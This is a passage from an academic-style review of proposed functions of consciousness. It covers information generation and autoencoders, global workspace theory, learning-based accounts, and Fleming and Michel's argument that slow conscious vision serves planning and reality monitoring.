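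Evidence that people can combine some information without awareness already challenges the list. Ludwig (2025), in *Against the Search for a General Theory of Consciousness*, therefore suggests a narrower possibility, that healthy adults need consciousness to combine visual information over more than a tenth of a second. This claim is clear, and experimenters can test it. But if its defenders respond to each counterexample by narrowing it again, it will eventually describe a few experiments and reveal little about consciousness.

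Pluralism is a problem for inferring the algorithm behind consciousness from its function, because the inference works only if the tasks consciousness helps with share a computational problem. If consciousness helps with vision, emotion and prejudice for unrelated reasons, those tasks may have nothing in common beyond a vague property like "flexibility", which many algorithms could provide. Researchers might then find several algorithms, or none that they could connect to consciousness in general.

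However, one algorithm can do several jobs. A shop can use the same sorting program to arrange its prices, customers' names and delivery dates. Shepherd and Bayne similarly point out that petrol from the same pump has different effects in different vehicles. So a long list of functions doesn't show that there are many algorithms behind them. Ludwig also allows that the functions may have something in common, and proposes that consciousness depends at least partly on unusually complex representations.

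Ludwig is more pessimistic in the 2025 essay, arguing that a general theory of consciousness is unattainable because experiences are as different as smelling petrol, planning a holiday and being severely depressed. On this view, a general theory would have to identify every feature unique to consciousness, in every creature that could have it. That requirement is too strong, because a theory could succeed by finding one feature that all conscious processes share and no unconscious process has, even if it left out many features that only some conscious processes have. The variety of experience makes such a feature harder to find, but it doesn't show that none exists.

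Hassin suggested in *Yes It Can* that conscious and unconscious processes are very similar at what Marr called the computational level, which describes the task, but may differ in their algorithms. If he is right, a list of tasks can't identify the conscious algorithm, because an unconscious one can do the same tasks. Researchers would have to compare how people do a task with and without awareness. GY could locate stripes in his blind field under the ordinary instruction, and the difference between how he and a sighted person did it became obvious only when he had to give the opposite answer.

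## Is consciousness for simulating, for sharing information or for learning?

The main proposals about what consciousness does suggest different reasons why GY could not give the location opposite the stripes, even though their location was clearly affecting his answers. His brain may not have built a representation of the stripes that he could work with. The information may have stayed in his visual system, cut off from whatever was holding the instruction. Or his brain may never have learned to keep track of what that part of his visual system was registering.

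Each of these explanations includes a procedure that could be the algorithm behind consciousness. Some of these procedures are much better specified than others.

### Simulating what isn't there

Kanai and colleagues start from tasks that seem to require consciousness, such as trace conditioning, in which the tone stops before the air puff arrives. The brain can't have a ready-made circuit for every pair of events at every possible delay, because even 1,000 recognisable events and ten possible delays would give about ten million combinations. The learner therefore has to pick the tone out of everything she has recently heard, seen and felt, and hold on to it through the silence. Kanai and colleagues compare this to forming a hypothesis about what predicts the puff. In delay conditioning, the tone is still sounding when the puff comes, so the neural activity from the two can interact directly.

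Kanai and colleagues find the same problem in DF's failure to post a card after a delay, and in planning. To plan, you have to predict the results of actions you haven't taken. For example, you can work out, without moving, what you would see if you waved a hand in front of your face. In all these cases the brain has to represent something that isn't reaching the senses. Kanai and colleagues call producing such representations information generation.

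This argument has to rely mostly on planning, because its other evidence is open to question. Several laboratories have found that awareness matters in delay conditioning too. Trace conditioning may not require the brain to generate anything, because neurons that responded to the tone could stay active until the puff. Kanai and colleagues themselves cite reports that people can hold information in working memory without awareness. DF's delayed posting also has other possible explanations.

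### How an autoencoder makes a picture

To explain what generating a representation involves, Kanai and colleagues use an analogy with a variational autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress data and rebuild it. Suppose the data are black-and-white photographs of faces, each with 4,096 pixels. The network's encoder reduces each photograph to a short list of numbers called the latent code, in this example just two. After training, one number might track which way the face is turned and the other how broadly it is smiling, although nobody specifies these roles in advance. The network's decoder turns the two numbers back into 4,096 pixels.

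The encoder doesn't give an exact value for each number in the code. It gives an average and a spread, and the network draws a value at random from that range. Training then adjusts the encoder and decoder to make this quantity as small as possible:

loss = reconstruction error + cost of the code

In the usual notation, for a picture x and a code z, this is

loss = −E[log p(x|z)] + KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

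In the reconstruction error, p(x|z) is the probability the decoder assigns to the original picture given only the code, and E is an average over the codes the encoder might produce. The error is large when this probability is low. With a common type of decoder, the error depends only on the squared differences between the original pixels and the rebuilt ones.

The penalty on the code measures how far the encoder's distribution of codes for this picture, q(z|x), is from a standard bell curve, p(z), which is the same for every picture. For a single number with average m and standard deviation s, the penalty is ½(m² + s² − ln s² − 1). An encoder that always gave an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 would have no penalty, but its code would contain no information about the picture. Moving the average from 0 to 2 adds 2 to the penalty, so it is worthwhile only if it reduces the reconstruction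 error by more than 2.

This penalty also makes the encoder less likely to give each photograph its own small, isolated range of codes, with nothing meaningful in between. The codes for similar faces overlap, so a point between them usually decodes into a plausible face. After training, someone can remove the encoder, choose two numbers, and decode them into a picture of a face that nobody has photographed.

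Kanai and colleagues think that the encoder compresses sensory information unconsciously and that the decoder produces experience by rebuilding it. They apply this to the brain using predictive coding, a theory in which higher brain areas send predictions to lower ones, and the lower areas send back the errors. The predictions play the role of the decoder and the errors that of the encoder. On this account, seeing a real face involves generating it, as imagining one does, but signals from the eyes supply detail that an imagined face lacks.

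The hypothesis therefore predicts that experience depends on feedback, meaning signals from higher brain areas to lower ones. Kanai and colleagues cite several studies in which people's reports of seeing something went along with extra feedback. These studies support the hypothesis only weakly, because Kanai and colleagues also say that information generation doesn't require feedback, and signals in a variational autoencoder travel in one direction only, from picture to code to picture. If feedback turned out to be unnecessary for experience, they could keep the hypothesis and give up only their account of how the brain generates information.

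### From pictures to plans

An animal that can generate the likely results of an action can try out several actions before taking one. Kanai and colleagues mention Dyna, a program by the computer scientist Richard Sutton that treats planning as trying things in one's head. They also borrow the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between creatures that learn only from the rewards and injuries they receive and creatures that test actions in an internal model. The first kind has to survive a danger to learn about it, while the second can avoid a danger it has never met. Kanai and colleagues suggest that consciousness began with the second kind.

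This leads to the clearer prediction that people can't use model-based control without consciousness. But even if experiments confirmed it, we wouldn't know that the decoder was responsible. The model-based animal that stopped pressing the lever for worthless food had to combine two facts, without needing to produce anything like a picture of the food. The predictions that planning requires may not need to contain sensory detail.

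### Is generating information enough for consciousness?

Kanai and colleagues distinguish two versions of their hypothesis. The weak version is that consciousness functions to generate and maintain representations detached from current input, so tasks that require such representations depend on consciousness. The strong version is that anything that generates information in this way is conscious, even a fairly simple machine. They acknowledge that many readers will find the strong version unlikely, but leave open the possibility that a variational autoencoder is conscious.

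In *The science of consciousness does not need another theory*, the philosopher Wiese (2020) accepts that information generation is probably necessary for most conscious experience but denies that it is sufficient. The evidence suggests at most that responding after a delay and acting on a plan require both consciousness and information generation. It doesn't follow that consciousness requires information generation, or the reverse. Similarly, working as a lifeguard requires both being awake and being able to swim, but many people who are awake can't swim.

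Wiese gives three reasons for rejecting the strong version. The first is that working memory may sometimes be unconscious, although researchers still disagree about the possible cases. The second is that "information generation" is too general, just as "coloured" is more general than "blue". Some particular way of generating information might be sufficient for consciousness, but Wiese thinks it would at least have to be connected to possible actions, and an autoencoder can't act. The third is that Wiese considers it more useful to ask what existing theories have in common than to add another. Information generation could then serve as a "minimal unifying model", which describes a feature that most conscious states share and leaves the details for later work.

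This is a sensible proposal, but agreement between theories is not strong evidence, because their supporters may share the same mistaken assumptions. Wiese also makes an exception for experience without structure, such as the bare awareness that some people report from dreamless sleep. If such experience exists, information generation isn't necessary for all consciousness either.

Movement provides another reason to doubt the strong version. The passenger on the bus corrects her balance without noticing, and many researchers think the brain controls movement partly by predicting what each movement will feel like. Wiese uses these predictions as an example of information generation, in which the intention to move is the compressed representation and the predicted sensations are the decompressed one. If the passenger's brain generates such predictions while she is thinking about something else,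 generating them can't be enough to make them conscious.

Kanai and colleagues expect consciousness to involve using generative models "offline", meaning separated from current input. They could reply that only offline generation counts, but they also want to explain the experience of seeing a face that is really there, which isn't offline. They say they still need to define information generation more formally, and the definition would have to include ordinary seeing but exclude balance. In more recent work with Ma, Kanai also requires the parts of a conscious system to influence one another, which seems to rule out a plain autoencoder.

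### Sharing information across the brain

Global workspace theory starts from the observation that the brain does many things at once without our noticing, while we are conscious of very little at any moment. Once we are conscious of something, we can do almost anything with it, such as remember it, describe it, worry about it or change our plans because of it. The psychologist Bernard Baars proposed in the 1980s that consciousness gets information from one specialised system to all the others. Stanislas Dehaene and his colleagues later modelled how groups of neurons might do this.

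Suppose a driver announces that the bridge is closed while a passenger's phone is buzzing, somebody is talking behind her, and she is getting hungry. Different systems in her brain process all of this unconsciously and in parallel. The results then compete for the workspace, a network of neurons whose long connections link distant parts of the brain. Signals that are loud, sudden or relevant to what she is doing have an advantage. Because she wants to cross the river, attention strengthens the signal from the announcement.

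If the announcement's signal is strong enough, it sets off what Dehaene calls ignition. Neurons in the workspace excite one another and the sensory areas that sent the signal, so the activity grows, spreads and continues after the sound has ended. This activity also suppresses competing signals. A weaker signal might be processed in the auditory system and then die away.

A toy calculation shows why the outcome would be all or nothing. Suppose activity ranges from 0 to 1, and activity of x at one moment produces activity of 3x² − 2x³ at the next. If it starts at 0.4, it falls to 0.35, 0.28, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.03. If it starts at 0.6, it rises to 0.65, 0.72, 0.80, 0.90 and 0.97. Two signals that start fairly close together end up near opposite ends of the range. Real networks are far more complicated, but mutual excitation can have the same effect in them.

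The workspace then broadcasts the content to the specialised systems. Memory can retrieve another route, the language system can put the news into words, and the systems that control movement can get her ready to leave the bus. None of them needs a special connection to the part of the brain that understood the announcement. Broadcasting would therefore support flexible behaviour, because systems that have never worked together can use the same information for a new purpose. But because the workspace only delivers information, it explains how news of the closure reaches the passenger's planning, but not how she compares the routes to make a plan.

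### Does the workspace fit the evidence?

The theory naturally explains GY's behaviour if information about the stripes could influence his guesses through established connections but couldn't reach the system applying the instruction. The theory also fits the experiment in which people learned the values of visible symbols but couldn't use those values when a mask hid the symbols. Choosing correctly required only a stored value, not imagination, so the simulation hypothesis doesn't obviously explain the failure. The failure would be expected if a symbol has to reach the workspace before it can be connected with its value and an action. However, the masks may have been too strong for the brain to identify the symbols at all.

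One of the workspace theory's more precise predictions did badly in tests published in 2025. Its supporters had agreed on the tests in advance with supporters of a rival, integrated information theory, which connects consciousness with how much the parts of a system affect one another as a whole. Supporters of the workspace expected a second burst of ignition when a picture disappeared from the screen, because what people were conscious of had changed. The researchers mostly didn't find it. The participants had no reason to attend to the picture's disappearance, which a defender could use to explain the result, but this was already true when the prediction was made.

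The test's results also challenged the rival theory's predictions. Safron, Klimaj and Sheikhbahaee (2026), in *Integrated World Modeling Theory (IWMT) and the Human Consciousness Hypothesis (HCH)*, call the test inconclusive. They suggest that the two theories may describe different things. The workspace would explain access, while activity further back in the brain would explain experience.

Broadcasting makes information available in just the way that Block's access consciousness requires. The most serious objection to global workspace theory is that it could be entirely right about access and still not explain why anyone experiences what the brain broadcasts. Safron and colleagues argue that a system could have a working global workspace and no experience at all. They think experience also requires a coherent model of the system itself and its surroundings, and a body (possibly a virtual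 one) through which the system acts and receives the results of its actions.

Dehaene argues that consciousness is the sharing of information across the brain, and that the sense that this leaves something unexplained will fade as the science improves. He may be right, but evidence that sharing accompanies people's reports of experience can't establish that the two are identical, because reporting anything requires sharing it across the brain.

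The theory's procedure is at least definite enough to write down. The computer scientists Lenore and Manuel Blum have designed a Conscious Turing Machine, which combines Baars's workspace with Alan Turing's simple mathematical model of a computer. In their abstracts in the *MoC3 Conference Booklet 2022* (2022), published by the Oxford research network OMCAN, they describe it as much too simple to be a model of the brain, but they hope it will explain features of consciousness in any animal or machine with the same general organisation. Many people will doubt that so simple a machine would experience anything, and small networks raise the same difficulty for theories of consciousness in general.

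### Consciousness as the beginning of learning

Joscha Bach, a cognitive scientist and AI researcher, thinks the function of consciousness is to help a mind organise itself. He and Hikari Sorensen wrote an essay on this idea, the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis, for the California Institute for Machine Consciousness (CIMC), which Bach founded. Deep Tech Week's *California Institute for Machine Consciousness* (2026) summarises the hypothesis as the claim that a general-purpose computer with enough resources can implement consciousness through self-organised "second-order perception" that makes its representations more coherent.

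That claim about machines depends on claims about what consciousness does in humans. Safron and colleagues call these the Human Consciousness Hypothesis and set out three principles: genesis, coherence and second-order perception.

Genesis means that consciousness comes early. Bach treats it as a learning algorithm that a brain needs in order to become sophisticated, whereas most theories treat it as something that a sophisticated brain achieves. The cells of a developing brain have to arrive at a learning method by interacting with their neighbours, since no engineer installs one. In the summary of his talk *Consciousness as a coherence-inducing operator*, Bach conjectures that consciousness is the simplest algorithm that such a system can discover.

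The algorithm is supposed to increase coherence. Suppose our passenger believes she is travelling north, remembers that the station is south of her stop, and thinks she has just seen the station ahead. These can't all be right. According to the coherence principle, consciousness directs attention to conflicts like this one in order to reduce them. She might resolve the conflict by looking again and finding that the building is a museum.

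Second-order perception is perceiving that one is perceiving something while perceiving it. The passenger sees a building and is also aware of seeing it. This could help with coherence. If she can tell that she identified the building from a quick glance but knows the station's location from years of commuting, she knows which to check.

Closer To Truth's *Bach's Cortical Conductor Theory* describes an earlier version of the idea, in which a "conductor" in the prefrontal cortex coordinates the rest of the cortex and records what it has attended to. Conscious experience is the most recent memory in this record. Bach thought that without the conductor we would be "sleepwalkers" who could perceive and move but not reflect. The prefrontal cortex is among the last parts of the brain to mature, so this version is hard to reconcile with the claim that consciousness comes first.

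### What supports the learning hypothesis?

The case for these principles draws mainly on analogies and introspection. In *Testing the Machine Consciousness Hypothesis*, Stephen Fitz, who works with CIMC, begins by describing how he would decide to attend to his breath while meditating, then find a few minutes later that his mind had wandered. He realised that he had chosen neither to wander nor to notice, and concludes that the self is more like a narrator than a commander. He then compares the brain to other groups that coordinate without a leader, such as the cells that repair a damaged body.

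These comparisons make it easier to believe that a unified self could arise from many small parts, but they don't show that consciousness helps those parts learn. The observation about meditation might even suggest that it doesn't, since Halligan and Oakley also compare awareness to a narrative and conclude that it does nothing.

Fitz argues that a theory can be valuable before it makes new predictions, and gives Newton's theory of gravity as an example. Astronomers could already predict the planets' movements well, and Newton's achievement was to explain them. But Newton also derived those movements mathematically, so people could check his theory against existing observations. The learning hypothesis has no comparable derivation of, for example, which kinds of conditioning people can acquire without awareness.

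If consciousness is what deals with conflicts between representations, people should have difficulty adjusting to conflicts they aren't aware of. But the students in Desender and colleagues' experiment adjusted after a conflict with a hidden number as well as after one with a visible number. Supporters could answer that this was a very small conflict, between two key presses, and that consciousness is for larger ones, but they would then have to say how large a conflict must be to require consciousness.

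The genesis principle is much harder to test in this way because it concerns what being conscious at all does for a developing mind, while nearly all the learning experiments hide one stimulus from an adult. The principle also needs a qualification if it treats consciousness as a prerequisite for complex intelligence. Rutt's list of topics for his interview with Bach, *EP 334 Worldviews Joscha Bach*, describes the self-driving car as highly intelligent but not conscious. If that is right, consciousness could be a prerequisite only for minds that have to organise themselves, not for those that engineers design.

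Chopra (2026), in *AI Consciousness Requires Validated Models of Human Consciousness*, recommends first building models that predict measurable features of consciousness in people, then checking those predictions, and only afterwards applying the models to AI. CIMC, by contrast, prefers to evaluate its hypotheses partly by building artificial systems. Building a system can show whether second-order perception speeds up learning, but evidence linking second-order perception to experience would still have to come from humans.

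### How much of the algorithm is there?

CIMC's *Foundational White Paper*, a short introduction to the full document, describes consciousness as something to characterise formally, implement and test. Bach's talk presented some properties of the algorithm to "get closer to a specification", so he did not have one at that stage. He describes consciousness as an operator, meaning a rule that determines what the brain's current representations become next. This identifies the type of thing the algorithm is, but any computer program could be described the same way.

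Fitz outlines a more concrete system to study. Its base is a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that each change according to a simple rule about their neighbours. Many small neural networks each observe part of the grid, predict what will happen there and exchange imperfect messages with the others. Fitz suggests that consciousness arises from this communication, as the networks settle on a shared model that includes themselves. So far this is only a plan for a long research programme. The proposal also fits awkwardly with the genesis principle, because Fitz says minds appear once a system is complex enough to model its own modelling, which sounds like a late stage of development.

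Any version needs a way to measure coherence and balance it against accuracy. If the only goal were to reduce the number of conflicts between representations, the passenger could succeed by ignoring the building or forgetting where the station is, and a mind with only one belief would have no conflicts at all. The autoencoder's training objective includes such a balance, since a simple code incurs a small penalty but causes large reconstruction errors. A usable specification of Bach's algorithm would need something similar, as well as a rule for deciding which representation to change when two conflict.

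### Or does the brain learn to be conscious?

In *Learning to be conscious*, Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues also connect consciousness with learning but reverse the order. They propose that the brain learns unconsciously from the start and that consciousness is one of the things it learns.

They point out that a thermostat is sensitive to temperature without being aware of it, and suggest that a conscious creature must also be sensitive to its own sensitivity. Practised typists illustrate the difference. Their fingers find the right keys, but many of them would struggle to say which letters are next to G, because the knowledge that guides their typing isn't available to the rest of the system.

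To make such knowledge available, the brain has to redescribe its own activity. Cleeremans and colleagues illustrate this with three neurons. If activity in neuron A regularly leads to activity in neuron B, the connection between them contains information about that relationship, but no other part of the brain can use it. If neuron C learns to respond to the relationship, its activity can pass the information on. On a larger scale, one network learns about the world, while a second receives the first's internal states as input and learns to judge them, for example by estimating how likely the first is to be right.

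For Cleeremans and colleagues, how suitable a representation is for redescription depends on its strength, how long it lasts and how easy it is to distinguish from others. Weak representations, such as those from masked pictures, have too little effect on behaviour to need controlling. Very strong ones, such as those behind a practised skill, can usually run without control. Those in between affect behaviour but aren't yet reliable, so they benefit most from control and are the most likely to become conscious. This predicts that awareness of a skill should first increase and then fade as someone practises. It would also explain why readers who count the letter F in a passage often miss the ones in "of", which they have learned to read automatically.

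The brain learns about itself partly by learning about the world and other people. Cleeremans and colleagues describe three connected loops, in which the brain predicts its own activity, the effects of its actions on the world, and the effects of its actions on other people. By working out what others think and feel, a child acquires a model of what it is to have a mind, which she can then apply to herself. Cleeremans and colleagues also think that conscious creatures must have learned to care about some of their states more than others. The program AlphaGo, for example, could play Go better than any human but had no reasons of its own for playing.

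Their group has built simple networks of this kind, which reproduce many of the ways in which people's confidence doesn't match their performance. But they admit that there is little direct evidence that the brain learns about itself as they propose. A second network that estimates whether the first is right could also be very small, and hardly anyone would think it conscious. They can reply that it would lack the social life, the body and the concerns that their full theory requires, but that leaves open which of these makes the difference, and why. Cleeremans and colleagues expect some people to object that their account is "just a mechanism", and answer that any scientific explanation of consciousness will have to be one. That is fair, but one can agree and still doubt that this is the right mechanism.

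### Rivals or parts of one system?

Several of these researchers think their proposals fit together. Kanai, in another abstract in the OMCAN booklet, reinterprets the workspace as a latent space that the brain's specialised systems share. Vision, hearing and movement presumably represent things in different formats. If 20 systems had to translate directly into one another's formats, they would need 380 translators, one for each direction between each pair. With a common format, they would need only 40, because each system would need just one encoder to write into the shared space and one decoder to read from it. Broadcasting would then involve generating information, because each system would have to unpack the shared code into its own format.

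Learning could explain where the shared workspace comes from. Cleeremans and colleagues suggest that it may develop as the brain repeatedly redescribes its own activity to improve control over its actions. Safron and colleagues go further, drawing on the workspace, integrated information theory and the idea that the brain is a generative model. In their theory, the brain learns a model of the body and its surroundings, and the workspace combines the senses into one estimate of what is happening, fast enough to guide the next action. They propose that experience is what it is like to be this process. They treat the three principles from Bach's institute as a separate proposal that agrees closely with their own.

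A brain could well simulate, share information and learn, but the proposals disagree about which of these matters for consciousness. Kanai and colleagues were willing to consider that a decoder might be conscious without a workspace or a body. Safron and colleagues think consciousness requires a body, and that a workspace without a suitable world model would experience nothing. If consciousness is the algorithm that starts learning, as Bach proposes, a baby should be conscious before she has learned much about herself. On Cleeremans's account, she may have to learn about herself first.

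Combining the proposals also makes it harder to infer an algorithm from what people can't do without awareness. A mask that keeps a picture out of the workspace may also stop the brain from simulating with it or redescribing it, so a failure could result from losing sharing, simulation or redescription. Experimenters need tasks that require one and not the others. Choosing a response to a familiar symbol comes close to requiring sharing without simulation, and people failed at it when they couldn't see the symbol. To test simulation without sharing, an experimenter could hide a picture with a piece missing and look for signs that the visual system had filled in the gap. If it had, but people reported seeing nothing and did no better than chance on a long forced-choice test, the brain would have generated the missing piece without any sign that they had experienced it.

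## Is consciousness for planning and for telling perception from imagination?

The neuroscientist Stephen Fleming and the philosopher Matthias Michel try to infer the function of conscious vision from its speed. If you duck a thrown apple before you consciously see it, consciously seeing it can't have made you duck. They argue that conscious vision typically takes about a third of a second or more, which is too slow for ducking but not for planning. On their account, conscious vision gives the brain a settled view of what is really there, from which it can plan without mistaking its own simulations for perception. A journal published 34 commentaries on their argument in June 2026, and between them the critics disputed nearly every step.

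### How long does it take to see something?

Signals from the eye take about 50 milliseconds to reach the visual cortex. Theories disagree about how much later experience begins, with estimates from about 150 to 350 milliseconds after the stimulus. Fleming and Michel therefore rely on postdictive effects, in which a later event changes how an earlier stimulus looks. In one kind of masking, a mask that appears 70 milliseconds after a shape makes the shape invisible. Fleming and Michel argue that the mask would have come too late if people were already conscious of the shape, so conscious perception must take at least 70 milliseconds. Other effects raise the minimum. A rectangle that appears 200 milliseconds after two aligned line segments can still make them look misaligned. Drawing people's attention to where a pattern has just been can make them more likely to report it, even 400 milliseconds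 after it has gone.

The longest delay comes from a series of experiments by Drissi-Daoudi, Doerig and Herzog (2019), in *Feature integration within discrete time windows*. In the first, ten people saw a vertical line flash for 20 milliseconds in the centre of a screen. Its lower half was slightly to the left or right of its upper half. Then came 18 pairs of straight lines, each pair a little further out than the last, which looked like two streams of lines moving apart. People couldn't see the central line, because the later ones masked it, but the moving lines seemed to have its offset. The experimenters adjusted the size of the offset until each person could report its direction about 75% of the time.

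They then gave one of the later lines an offset in the opposite direction. When this line came 290 or 450 milliseconds after the central one, the two offsets cancelled out, and people's answers matched the central offset about half the time. When it came after 570 milliseconds, their answers matched the central offset about a quarter of the time, because people were reporting the later offset instead.

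At first the participants didn't know how many lines had an offset. The experimenters then explained the display and asked them to report only the first offset. Nobody could do this when the offsets were 290 milliseconds apart, but about half could at 450 milliseconds. So the often-quoted figure of 450 milliseconds applies only to some people.

Whether two offsets combined didn't depend only on how close together they were. An offset at 330 milliseconds combined with the central one but not with another at 490, although the second gap was only half as long. Drissi-Daoudi and colleagues suggest that the brain collects information unconsciously during a window that opens when the stimulus appears, and that people perceive the result all at once when the window closes. Their computer model counts an offset in one direction as +1, an offset in the other as −1 and a straight line as 0. It stores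 these values separately and adds them up after about 425 milliseconds. Two opposite offsets add up to zero, so the model picks a direction at random.

People can respond to pictures much faster than this. If two pictures appear side by side and one contains an animal, people can start moving their eyes towards that picture in less than 150 milliseconds. Fleming and Michel conclude that unconscious vision probably guides such quick responses.

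A baseball thrown at 100 miles an hour reaches the batter in about 375 milliseconds. If conscious vision took 350 milliseconds, he would still be consciously seeing the ball leave the pitcher's hand when he swung, but batters notice no such lag. Fleming and Michel answer that an experience can present the swing and the approaching ball as simultaneous, even if the experience occurs after both.

### Could people see quickly and revise later?

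Phillips denies that postdiction shows any such delay. He thinks people may become conscious of something quickly but incompletely, and that later information changes what they experience. Someone watching the lines might see movement first and the fine details afterwards. There would be no single moment at which they became conscious of the lines, and their early experience could still guide an action.

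Phillips cites experiments by Lachter and colleagues in which people were better at detecting a masked target when they answered quickly than when they took their time. We would expect this if they saw the target briefly and then lost it. Fleming and Michel could say that unconscious information guided the quick answers, but Phillips points out that they can't assume this, because it is what's in dispute.

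Fleming and Michel anticipated part of this objection. Researchers generally accept that a mask makes a shape invisible if people attend to the shape, deny seeing it and can't identify it in a forced choice. The line experiment meets much the same standard, so anyone who thinks that people briefly experienced the first offset needs a reason to treat ordinary masking differently. This is a fair challenge, but someone could reply that masked shapes are briefly conscious too.

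Fleming and Michel also cite an experiment by Cowan and Greenspahn. A target appeared on the left and then, 100 milliseconds later, on the right, which looked like continuous movement. On other trials it appeared on the left twice, so people couldn't predict the movement. They responded just as quickly when told to wait until the target reached the end as when told to respond at the midpoint. Fleming and Michel argue that if people first saw the target arrive and only then filled in the movement, they should have responded to the endpoint sooner. Phillips replies that information about the movement may become available at the same time as information about the new position. Turner, Hogendoorn and Gwilliams, in *On the speed of conscious perception*, add that in some models the brain constantly updates its estimate of the recent past along with the present, and these models also predict equal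 response times.

Turner and colleagues think Fleming and Michel have confused when experience begins with how long the brain combines information. Two systems could process a stimulus in almost the same way, produce the same behaviour, and differ only in which stage was conscious. Brain recordings might eventually favour one account. For example, there is evidence that the brain waits about 450 milliseconds before deciding whether a speech sound was a "b" or a "p", which lets the rest of the word influence the decision. That makes slow conscious hearing more plausible, but it doesn't show what the listener experienced in the meantime.

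There is also direct evidence that conscious vision is faster. Railo, Revonsuo and Koivisto (2015), in *Behavioral and electrophysiological evidence for fast emergence of visual consciousness*, found that people could report in just over 200 milliseconds whether they had consciously seen a stimulus. Arstila and Railo (2026), in *Too slow to see?*, argue that conscious perception can emerge at about that time and guide behaviour, and that Fleming and Michel rely on rare effects. Fleming and Michel could reply that an unconscious signal triggered these reports and the experience came afterwards. But they accept people's reports as evidence of experience in the line experiment, so they would need a good reason to discount other reports for being fast.

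They say that conscious vision is typically slow, not that it always takes 450 milliseconds, and that the delay may depend on attention and on where in the visual field something appears. Balsdon and Jovanovic, in *What's taking so long for conscious vision?*, ask why there should be any strict lower limit if the delay can vary. The postdictive effects show that some details of what people see can remain unsettled for hundreds of milliseconds. But people may already experience something before those details are settled, so the effects don't rule out conscious vision guiding fast actions.

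### Why planning in particular?

Even if conscious vision is too slow for ducking, it could guide many other decisions without having a special role in planning. Browning and Veit, in *Evolution, time, and the observer*, agree that it is probably too slow for escaping an ambush, but they point out that animals make many decisions more slowly, such as when to move to another feeding place, where to shelter and how to deal with other members of their species.

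Fleming and Michel's evidence that consciousness is for planning includes the exclusion tasks, in which people such as GY can't respond with the opposite of what an unseen stimulus suggests. Fleming and Michel treat this as a failure to switch from habit to model-based control. But naming the opposite location only requires applying a rule to the stimulus. It doesn't obviously require predicting the consequences of an action, so the failure fits several other accounts of consciousness equally well.

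Their other argument is about timing. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus respond when the rat is in a particular place. These cells sometimes fire in a rapid sequence that corresponds to a path through a maze, although the rat isn't moving along it. Neuroscientists call this replay, and many think it helps animals compare routes. Each step takes about 20 to 50 milliseconds, and the whole sequence usually takes less than 200. In one study, the activity switched between two possible paths every 125 milliseconds.

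Planning is difficult if the starting point keeps changing, as when a predator moves while an animal is working out an escape route. Fleming and Michel suggest that conscious vision gives the brain a stable model of the past 300 to 500 milliseconds, long enough to run several quick simulations before the model updates. The idea is attractive, but the match in timing is weak evidence for it because many brain processes take a few hundred milliseconds. Also, if Phillips is right, conscious vision doesn't have a fixed duration to match.

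### Did conscious vision evolve on land?

Planning an escape makes sense only if there is time to carry out the plan. Fleming and Michel use the term "sensory horizon" for the distance at which an animal can detect something new without moving. Water scatters and absorbs light, so this distance is usually short for a fish. A beam of bluish light loses 63% of its strength within 24 metres in clear ocean water and within two to seven metres in coastal or fresh water. In air, it travels more than 25 kilometres before losing as much.

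When vertebrates moved onto land nearly 400 million years ago, the distance they could see grew about a hundredfold, so the volume of space they could see grew about a millionfold. *A short natural history of mental time travels* says that fish live in a world where things appear suddenly and mostly within striking range, and that they rely on a very fast escape circuit. Fleming and Michel propose that most fish have no use for slow conscious vision, and that it evolved after animals could see danger coming from far away.

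*Spatial planning with long visual range benefits escape from visual predators* (Mugan and MacIver, 2020) provides the best evidence that seeing farther favours planning. In its computer simulations, a prey animal had to cross a grid to a safe square while a predator chased it. One version of the prey planned before every move by simulating possible moves by itself and the predator, considering up to 5,000 future states. That let it look only about six moves ahead, because four possible directions per move give 4⁶, or 4,096, sequences of six moves. The other version acted from habit. It picked a path that had worked before and followed it to the end, whatever the predator did.

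In open spaces, the prey survived more often when it could see further, but at no visual range did planning give it a significant advantage over the habit of keeping to the edges. Planning was also no better than habit when obstacles filled most of the grid. It helped in between, where patches of open ground alternated with cover, which the prey could use to hide from the predator or mislead it. When Mugan and MacIver shortened the prey's view in these patchy settings, a prey that planned did no better than a far-sighted prey that acted from habit.

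They then compared their grids with real landscapes. Planning clearly helped in grids that resembled land, especially savannah, but not in those that resembled coral reefs or patches of seagrass. A long view therefore helped planning only when there was also the right amount of cover.

The simulation may exaggerate the benefit of planning, because the prey that acted from habit ignored the predator once it had chosen a path. Model-free control can take account of where the predator is. A real animal can learn to turn left when a predator appears on the right, without predicting anything. The results may therefore partly show the advantage of reacting to a predator over ignoring it.

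Several commentators dispute the claim about fish. Browning and Veit point out that aquatic animals' hearing, smell, and ability to sense electric fields and vibrations can reach much further than vision, so these senses might support planning even in murky water. Allen, in *Fish see further than you might think*, argues that fish can see predators and prey from far enough away to have time to respond even after a delay of 450 milliseconds. If a predator swims at two metres a second and a fish notices it two body lengths away, a ten-centimetre fish has a tenth of a second to react, while a one-metre fish has a second. Jablonka and Englander, in *Conscious vision in fish*, conclude from what is known about fish cognition and evolution that most fish probably have conscious vision.

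Fleming and Michel had allowed for exceptions such as dolphins, which find distant objects by echolocation, and possibly animals that live among coral. The simulations don't support the coral exception, since planning didn't help on reefs. They had also limited their main claim to vision, leaving open whether an animal without conscious vision might consciously feel pain. In *Looking ahead*, their reply to the commentaries, they discuss how far their conclusions apply to other senses and to aquatic animals. They still conclude that sensory horizons strongly constrain theories of consciousness and lead to new, testable hypotheses.

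How far an animal can sense constrains theories of planning, because an animal can't plan around a predator it hasn't detected. It also constrains theories of consciousness only if planning and consciousness occur together, which neither the physics of light nor the simulations can establish.

### Two problems for an animal that plans

If the brain uses its visual system to simulate events for planning as well as to see, it could mistake what it imagines for what it sees. Suppose you are standing by a fence and imagine the aggressive dog behind it jumping over. This should persuade you to move away from the fence, but not make you see a dog in mid-air and run. Reality monitoring means distinguishing signals caused by the outside world from signals the brain produced itself, and an animal that simulates a lot needs to be good at it.

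An animal that can see danger from a distance also has to decide when to stop looking. A fish that notices a predator at the last moment has no time to keep looking, but an animal on a hillside can look again, turn its head or wait for the shape in the grass to move. It may base its plan on a mistake if it stops too soon, or be caught if it waits too long. Fleming and Michel call this "Hamlet's problem in perception", borrowing the philosopher Jerry Fodor's phrase for the problem of knowing when to stop thinking.

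They propose that one mechanism solves both problems. A monitor estimates how reliable each signal in the visual system is. When a signal is reliable enough, the monitor marks it as showing the world as it is now and stops collecting evidence. The marked signals become conscious, and the brain bases its beliefs and plans on them. The rest, including most simulations, stay unconscious.

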